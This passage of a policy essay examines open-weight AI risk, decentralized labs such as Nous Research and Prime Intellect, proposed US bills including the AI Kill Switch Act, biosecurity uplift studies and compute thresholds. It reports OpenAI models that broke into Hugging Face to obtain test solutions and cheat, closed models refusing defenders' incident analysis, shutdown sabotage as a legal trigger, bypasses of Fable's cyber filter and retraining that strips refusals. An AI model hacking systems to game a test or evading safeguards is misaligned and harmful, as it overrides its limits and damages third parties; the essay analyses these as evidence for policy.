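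Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised a letter from security experts asking the government to reverse the order. He said the trouble started when Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, found ways past the filter meant to stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. But he knew of no evidence that Amazon had got Fable to do anything that other public models, including Chinese ones, couldn't do. Stamos thought officials had either misunderstood the findings or wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

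The shutdown was temporary, but it is better evidence for Nous's position than anything in the lab's own essay. A few officials decided who could use a leading model without needing a new licensing law, and customers who depended on it lost access on a Friday night.

It could not have done the same to a published model. If a hospital in Berlin had downloaded Fable, the hospital's copy would have kept running despite the order.

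Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that the White House had considered banning Chinese open models because models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were better than the American alternatives. Such a ban might affect Prime Intellect more than any law in the table, since its INTELLECT-3 started from a Chinese model.

### The July 2026 letter

An open letter appeared on July 24. Mowshowitz saw it as a response to the possible ban on Chinese models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought it was meant to prevent restrictions on open weights more generally, and thought the worry about them was reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

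Microsoft's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 organisations as signatories by August 3, including Nous Research and Prime Intellect but not Pluralis, Gensyn or Covenant AI. Nous and Prime Intellect were not among the 25 signatories of the first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), so they joined later and probably had little say in the wording. The original 25 include the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, so Weisser exaggerated in calling Europe's AI industry dead.

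The signatories ask policymakers for four things:

- Give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.
- Invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation.
- Avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.
- Protect distillation, which means using one model's output to help train another, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

The first two requests, both for public spending, are closer to Konwinski's research commons than to a free market. The request about distillation matters to Nous because other companies' models helped write the training examples for Hermes 4.

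The letter is more candid about risk than Nous's essay. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In 2024 Nous wrote that the portrayal of open-source software as inherently dangerous "couldn't be further from the truth". It argued that all software leaks anyway, which implied that publishing a model made little difference. By signing the letter, Nous has accepted that publishing a model makes a permanent difference.

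This doesn't prove that Nous changed its mind, since a company that signs a letter with 270 others may support its requests without agreeing with the rest. But critics can now fairly ask both labs what they plan to do about a risk they have publicly acknowledged.

The letter's signatories answer with points Weisser and Nous had already made about equal access for defenders and open inspection. The signatories apply the argument about defenders only to cybersecurity, and they do not discuss biological weapons, loss of control or extinction.

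The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible for problems people can fix afterwards, but it works badly for a release that nobody can reverse. The word "premature" allows for restrictions later, but the signatories do not say what evidence would justify them.

The two labs' tone has also changed since their earlier statements. The letter is about American leadership, and Nous Research's 2026 website includes "Leading the American Open Source Movement" in the company's mission. The 2024 essay had called politicians possibly the worst people to trust with AI. Asking the government for money and computing power doesn't contradict that, but it does mean depending on the government for them.

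Anthropic did not sign. It responded three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about misuse and large-scale distillation.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nous also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group with a more practical purpose. Led by the chip company NVIDIA, the alliance began on July 27 to develop and share open tools for finding and repairing weaknesses in software and AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists Nous among the inaugural partners, and Nous is also on the longer list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Prime Intellect is on neither list, but joining was optional and the company may have had other priorities, so its absence is weak evidence of its views on security.

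The Alliance's best argument comes from the attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion, closed AI tools blocked their requests because the tools could not distinguish defenders from attackers. NVIDIA says Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contain the attack.

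This is a real benefit of openness, and the kind Nous predicted when it complained about models that refuse too much. A company could get a similar benefit from a closed model by arranging special access in advance, but a small organisation probably wouldn't think of that until it was under attack. The example also weakens the case for banning Chinese models, since GLM is Chinese.

NVIDIA goes further than the July letter in describing what should accompany openness, calling for strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs. It also says that safety depends on the whole agent, including its permissions and logs, not only on the model. Nous's Hermes 3 report takes a similar view, that guardrails belong in the system around the model, and Nous now makes such a system, Hermes Agent. As a member, Nous has an opportunity to show what those guardrails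 should be. NVIDIA describes contributions from several members, including itself, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but none from Nous.

NVIDIA also asks policymakers to avoid "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems, but says the world needs both open and closed models. Weisser goes further and wants all frontier models to be open.

### The FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts

Two federal bills came out on July 23, the day before the letter. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 270-page draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the draft came two days after the White House asked for early access to AI models so it could examine them.

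The bill would require companies training the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The heaviest duties would fall on other companies unless Nous or Prime Intellect becomes much bigger.

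Mowshowitz described the bill as essentially a national version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with a new power to order emergency shutdowns. He also mentioned a "full licensing scheme" for companies with very large revenue and spending on AI, but said he had not yet studied the bill in full. Saxena's summary describes reports and audits but no licences. If Mowshowitz is right, Nous's old complaint about licences has become more accurate, although the scheme would not cover companies like Nous.

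The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would apply to a company that offers outside users a hosted AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and used a model that cost over $100 million to train. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would have to be able to block users, disable particular abilities, reduce the system's computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents, such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself.

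The bill might not have covered the incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face started during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, raised another objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He feared that companies would do the minimum the government required instead of competing to be safer. This can happen, but a company that can't stop its own model would still be safer if it could.

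The Kill Switch Act covers only hosted systems above its limits, so it largely does not apply to open models. In effect, this gives closed models the stricter rules that Weisser wanted, though the sponsors probably chose this scope only because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. The July letter mentions neither bill, so the two labs' signatures on it don't show what they think of either.

### Whether a law can exempt every open model

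Mowshowitz thinks that the exemption reveals a deeper problem. He argues that no law can do both of these things:

1. Let anyone publish any model, provided that it is open, whatever the government thinks of the danger.
2. Deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks.

If an open model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, a law that always permits its release leaves out the most dangerous case. Mowshowitz complains that even when a bill puts strict rules on closed labs and none on open models, opponents accuse it of "killing open source" because a regulator might someday change the thresholds.

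He is right about an absolute exemption. The best reply is that a law can reduce catastrophic risk without restricting model releases, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Buterin takes this approach, which might be enough for some dangers. It offers much less protection against an AI system that nobody controls, or attacks that come faster than people can patch their software.

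Mowshowitz is less fair to the worry about thresholds. A large closed company can comply with a shutdown rule by hiring more engineers, but a lab that has already published its weights can't comply at all, so a small change in definition could decide whether it survives. He answers that a government determined to stop open models already has other ways to do so. The June order is evidence for this, but officials already having one such power is not a good reason to give them another.

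Lambert and Xu (2026) argue against a ban in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, published a week after the Fable order. Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects, which later signed the July letter. He and Kevin Xu argue that open source has helped students learn, let people start companies cheaply and kept monopolies in check. They think open models now give people an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Linux did to Windows. A company that runs an open model on its own computers also keeps its data to itself.

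On China, they argue that restricting open models would backfire. American start-ups use Chinese open models because they are good and cheap. Under restrictions, America would lose these benefits, and the rest of the world would adopt China's models anyway. They want America to invest in better open models of its own instead.

This is a strong case against banning the open models of mid-2026, most of which people use for ordinary work, but a much weaker one for publishing everything in future. Lambert and Xu ask whether AI changes any of the lessons of open-source software and answer "No", but their examples are operating systems and phones. Linux can't advise someone on growing a virus, as an AI model might. They concede that the security implications of open models are worth monitoring as those models approach the frontier, but they don't say what should happen if the monitoring reveals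 something alarming.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz's argument requires only that the government be able to stop some release at some point, and Lambert and Xu's requires only that it not stop the useful models people have now. A law could meet both conditions by leaving open models alone until they passed a specified level of danger. The main dispute would then be over who tests the models and where to set that level, and the labs have said little about either.

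### The position in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. Keith (2026) reported on December 2, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law. The Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee and the FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he can reintroduce it in January from a stronger position, since Democrats won both chambers in November and his House colleagues elected him caucus chair.

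The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should limit state regulation. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers would then face less uniform rules, and small labs would have to keep tracking each state's laws.

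Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Trahan might go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Prime Intellect announced in July that it planned to automate AI research, so this part of the bill is the most relevant to it, even if the company is still too small for the bill to cover.

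The same prospect worries people inside the largest companies. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. More calls to slow down followed in the autumn.

It is unclear whether Nous or Prime Intellect has responded to any of them. The absence of their staff from the July 28 letter would not indicate their position, because the letter came from employees of the leading companies. The labs' answer matters because an agreement to pace AI development would have to include anyone able to catch up with the leaders, and Prime Intellect says it is racing to catch up.

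## Does releasing weights make catastrophic misuse more likely?

Whether any of these laws should cover open models depends on how much danger releasing the weights adds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the industry letter on Anthropic's website on July 27, 2026. He wrote that open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

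Amodei nonetheless opposes banning American businesses from using open models, because the terrorists and criminals he worries about are seldom legitimate American businesses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He also welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so Nous Research and Prime Intellect would probably have to do little under his plan today.

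The letter's signatories think wide access helps defenders, but he thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers. He fears, for example, that capable models could let attackers quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry that testing should settle, and admits that the testing would have to include China to be effective.

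Anthropic sells closed models, so readers may discount his view. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells nothing, makes the same points about guardrails, monitoring and withdrawal in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Few people dispute these points. How much harm follows is harder to settle, and depends on what the models can do for an attacker and what the attacker could already get elsewhere.

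### What novices gained in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading chatbots of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions.

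Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, with no teacher and no written instructions. Their tasks were a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. To complete the core sequence of tasks, they had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce virus particles.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every procedure, even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

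This result supports Nous's comparison of language models with celebrity cookbooks. Written advice didn't give novices the skills of a virologist, and the chatbots often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Unlike a cookbook, a chatbot can examine photographs, and about 60% of the AI users uploaded images. However, those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

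However, the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures don't prove that AI doesn't help.

Five beginners in the internet group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. The tasks were easier than a real attack because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Still, the result suggests that inexperience is a weaker barrier than the cookbook comparison implies, and that control over materials matters more.

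The trial also can't show how AI affects the performance of people with laboratory experience, or how newer models would affect anyone's. The newest model in it was Claude Opus 4.1, which became available four days before the trial ended. No known trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

### What experts gained on paper

For newer models, the main evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 assessed the model against two levels of danger. At the first, CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. At the second, CB-2, it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

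Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic reached the same judgement about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

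The sample was only six teams, and none worked without Mythos 5, so the time saved is an estimate. The teams also only wrote plans and did no laboratory work, which is where Hong's novices got stuck. Anthropic found Mythos 5 weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, and an attacker would need to do both. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out how much the Mythos 5.1 decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Few organisations could repeat those evaluations.

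The results of Hong's trial and Anthropic's exercise are easy to reconcile, because a beginner with an excellent plan still spills things and kills the cells, while a trained biologist can carry out the plan and spot some of the model's errors. If this explanation is right, publishing a model as strong as Mythos 5 would most help small teams that have laboratory skills but lack a particular speciality. There are far fewer such people than novices, but each is much more dangerous.

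Anthropic keeps this help from most of them by giving Mythos 5 only to vetted users and blocking advanced biology in Fable 5. It admits that a determined and well-resourced state would still have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. This supports Nous's worry about leaks to states, but not to terrorist groups.

### What happens when someone retrains an open model

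Developers used to assess an open release by counting how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b, the researchers retrained a private copy to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

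Retraining gpt-oss cut its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. The retrained model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. It was generally the best open model at biology, though mostly by small margins. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival open models the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

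OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked the right question and published the answer. The result is also dated, because it concerned a model from August 2025 and the attackers and rivals of that time.

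If refusals can be removed so easily, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea. They trained several language models from scratch, some on text from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at anything else the researchers measured. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

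But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined this with retraining. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. Partial filtering may not work at all. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues could see no effect on its biology scores.

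Filtering has to happen before training, but the decentralized labs built the largest Hermes models and INTELLECT-3 on existing base models, whose knowledge the new models inherited. If the labs succeed in training large models of their own, they will be able to filter the data cheaply. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that fit their principles, because it needs no gatekeeper after release.

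### How far open models trail closed ones

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, which gives defenders time to prepare before an open model matches it. Several groups have tried to measure this delay.

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched a model nearly seven months older. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*.

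| Source | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2 only) | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2 only) | Hacking | About 4 months |
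| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. All the 2026 figures are between four and seven months. None covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other fields.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on a test of building attacks from known browser flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released only about two months earlier, scored 57.2. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. It had also not yet tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

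Six months is much too short to prepare vaccines against unknown viruses but long enough to fix many software flaws. But publishing a fix can help attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so software makers now need to get fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

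### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI said the models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to cheat.

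Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused to do much of the analysis of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours what they said would usually take days. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the attack log from leaving the company.

The case shows that defenders need capable models that will handle dangerous material, preferably ones they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for giving such models to everyone, since Anthropic could have cleared Hugging Face's security team in advance, as it does with users of Mythos 5. Hugging Face advised companies to choose a model they can run, and to check it, before an attack happens. It also said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

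The labs can still reply that even Hugging Face, at the centre of the AI industry, had no such clearance when it needed one.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against keeping AI in a "walled garden", because the harm came from a closed lab and involved no open weights. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe. But OpenAI's models caused the harm by accident, so the incident is better evidence about loss of control than about misuse. It doesn't show what criminals would do with an equally capable model of their own.

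Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, claims more broadly in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 within days because it has AI engineers and powerful processors, and most organisations have neither.

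### Documented misuse

In one known case, a Chinese-speaking hacker used a DeepSeek model and Hermes Agent, a product of the decentralized lab Nous, to break into exposed systems across Asia, sending instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The tools made the campaign considerably faster and larger. Rankiteo's *DeepSeek and Hermes Agent* summarises a July 30, 2026 report on the case by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

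The incident was ordinary crime or spying, not a catastrophe. Nous supplied the agent but not the model, and the hacker could probably have found another agent for free. Still, the case shows the limits of putting guardrails in the software around a model, because the attacker was running that software.

Security researchers at Cisco Talos observed a case more relevant to the Hermes models, in which an attacker gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored one, which complied. Releasing a model with fewer refusals risks making such misuse easier. But Talos also found that restricted models often complied when the attacker claimed to have permission, so the uncensored model saved one attacker some trouble, while others managed without one.

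No one is known to have used an open model to help cause mass deaths. This is mildly reassuring, though open models with strong hacking skills are only months old. Misuse of open models is also harder to discover, because no company has records of what a criminal does with a private copy.

### What Hermes and INTELLECT add

When a developer builds on a public model, the marginal risk comes from what that developer adds. Llama 3.1 405B was already public when Nous turned it into Hermes 4 405B. Nous mainly added written reasoning and a greater willingness to answer.

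Hermes's willingness to answer requests that other models refuse probably matters little for catastrophic risk. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with modest effort, and they note that uncensored versions of many open models were already public. Hermes helps people who lack the skill or money to retrain such a large model, but those people are also unlikely to be able to make a biological weapon. Its added reasoning didn't put it ahead of other open models either. Wallace and colleagues, writing in the same month as Nous, compared gpt-oss with the open models they considered the leading ones, which came from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba.

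Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by improving a public Chinese model at mathematics and coding, which may have made it somewhat better at hacking. The original model's developer has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so an attacker has little reason to choose INTELLECT-3.

Prime Intellect's training tools may add more to the risk of catastrophic misuse than its weights do. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study already had good reinforcement learning software, relevant data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing. Prime Intellect publishes this kind of software, and it works on models stronger than the company's own. Most people will use it harmlessly, and alternatives exist, such as HybridFlow, which Prime Intellect cites in its report. Still, better public tools let more people retrain a model as OpenAI did, and a test of INTELLECT-3 alone would not measure this effect.

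INTELLECT-1 needs a different defence because the team trained it from scratch (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024), so there was no public base model to compare it with. Its risk was low because it was small and weak. That defence will fail if decentralized training succeeds in producing leading models, and a lab that trains one from scratch can't say that somebody else had already released it.

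The gpt-oss release also shows how small marginal risks can add up. OpenAI defended it partly by showing that other open models were nearly as capable, and the next developer can cite gpt-oss in the same way. If each of fifteen releases raises the danger by 5% over the one before, together they roughly double it. A fixed limit, such as Anthropic's CB-1, avoids this problem because it doesn't move with each release.

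Neither lab is known to have published a test of whether a Hermes or INTELLECT model could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Nous's RefusalBench only counts refusals, which Wallace and colleagues consider the wrong measure for open weights. The METAGENE-1 team did consider misuse before publishing, but its model was built to analyze genetic material from sewage.

The lack of testing probably did little harm for the models released so far, but it would be a serious omission for a model near the frontier. The labs could start testing now at modest cost. They could remove the refusals from both the base model and their finished version, run public biology and hacking tests on each, and publish the difference. They could compare a model trained from scratch with the best open model available and also check its results against a fixed limit. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 from the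 downloaded weights and published its findings about three weeks after the model came out, so a lab that can't afford such tests could offer CAISI its weights before release.

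## Can compute thresholds and shutdown orders work on decentralized networks?

Amodei's plan to test models before release would work only if governments knew who was training powerful models and could make them wait. Lawmakers mostly use compute thresholds to decide which developers to watch. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vincent Weisser of Prime Intellect called regulating computing power "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous", and compared it, following the physicist David Deutsch, to regulating code or mathematics. He expects the hardware to move abroad, and he said compute governance makes no sense now that people can train models across decentralized networks.

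Decentralized networks are a serious problem for compute thresholds and shutdown orders only if they can train models near the frontier, because a threshold that misses only weak models does little harm. The rules must also fail against these networks, which depends on whether anyone organises the training, controls the hardware or can stop a run.

### How large the decentralized runs are

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked.

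Applying the rule of thumb for training computation, C = 6ND, to INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters and roughly 1 trillion tokens gives

C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

That is roughly 1/170 of the EU threshold. Covenant-72B had 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) in *Covenant-72B*, so

C = 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

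or about 1/21 of the EU threshold and 1/210 of California's.

The table applies the same formula to other models, including Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (2026) describes. For xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, it uses Epoch's estimate instead.

| Threshold or model | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold | Where the training took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1 | |
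| SB 53 and the revoked US order | 10²⁶ | 10 times | |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/390 | Internet, open to anyone |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 1/170 | Internet, approved contributors |
| Nous's Consilience 40B, first run | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/35 | Internet, approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/21 | Internet, open to anyone |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the base of Hermes 4 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times | Meta's data centres |
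| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | xAI's data centres |

None of the four decentralized runs comes near either threshold, but the EU's lighter duties start at a lower level of compute. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is a rough sign that a language model is general-purpose. Consilience and Covenant-72B exceed that figure, so the lighter duties may already apply to some decentralized training.

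Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four because it combined the largest scale with open participation. It also far outperformed the earlier models. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 32.7 for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2 for Consilience, which is about what guessing would achieve. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6. But *ImportAI 449* points out that Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the best decentralized model of March 2026 had roughly caught up with a model more than two and a half years old.

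Covenant was "open to anyone" only in a limited sense, since each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which ordinary people don't have at home. Pluralis-8B was much smaller, but most of its 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics cards, and the run took 40 days. Its use of consumer hardware may matter more to a regulator than Covenant's larger total compute, because a few hundred gaming computers are much harder to find than a data centre full of B200s.

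### The labs' biggest models used ordinary clusters

Neither Nous nor Prime Intellect used a decentralized network for its best-known large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says the INTELLECT-3 run took place "in a centralized setting", and Nous made Hermes 4 405B by further training Llama on 192 processors with conventional methods. These models are therefore not evidence that a decentralized network can escape a compute threshold.

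The labs had hoped to be further along. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million and that Prime Intellect aimed to have a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. INTELLECT-2, which was trained on a decentralized network, seemed to perform worse in one outside evaluation than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues were unsure whether the cause was the network or flaws common to this kind of reinforcement learning.

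### Hermes 4 405B and the rule on modified models

Hermes 4 405B is well above the EU threshold if one counts Meta's training of its base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be harsh to hold Nous responsible for all of that compute, and the Commission generally doesn't do so under its guidelines.

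Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version, with its own duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original poses systemic risk, a company that crosses this threshold also takes on the heavier duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Nous would have had to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to cross the threshold.

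Hermes 3 used about 390 million. Suppose, generously, that Hermes 4 used 100 billion. The calculation is then

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is less than 1% of Llama's training and about a fiftieth of the amount that would make Nous a provider. Meta would therefore remain responsible for the base model, and Nous would probably have no provider's duties for Hermes 4. SB 53 counts the original training and later modifications together, but the total for Hermes is still below California's higher threshold.

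The one-third rule spares small developers paperwork meant for large companies such as Meta. It also leaves a large gap, because modifications that take very little computation can greatly change a model's behaviour. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, and reinforcement learning that makes a model much better at reasoning can too. Decentralization does not cause this gap, which would exist even if every processor in the world were in a registered data centre.

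Decentralized networks could widen the gap in what compute thresholds cover. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging data. Nathan Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that many groups could probably gather enough hardware for this, even if training a large model from scratch stayed out of reach. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 already used more than 800 machines to generate attempts. A compute threshold is poorly suited to this kind of training. It would work better to test what the finished model can do and to require the original developer to test how dangerous its model becomes after retraining. OpenAI ran this second kind of test on gpt-oss.

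### Whether decentralized training can catch up

Epoch AI thinks that training a frontier-sized model over the internet is technically feasible. Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 with the simplest method and a typical home upload speed would take about 5,000 years, but developers have found much better methods. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, trained separately for 30 steps at a time and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* also claims that there is "no core technical blocker". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, more cautiously calls the results promising but preliminary, particularly for models of a few billion parameters, and says the field still needs a standard way to compare the full cost with that of ordinary training.

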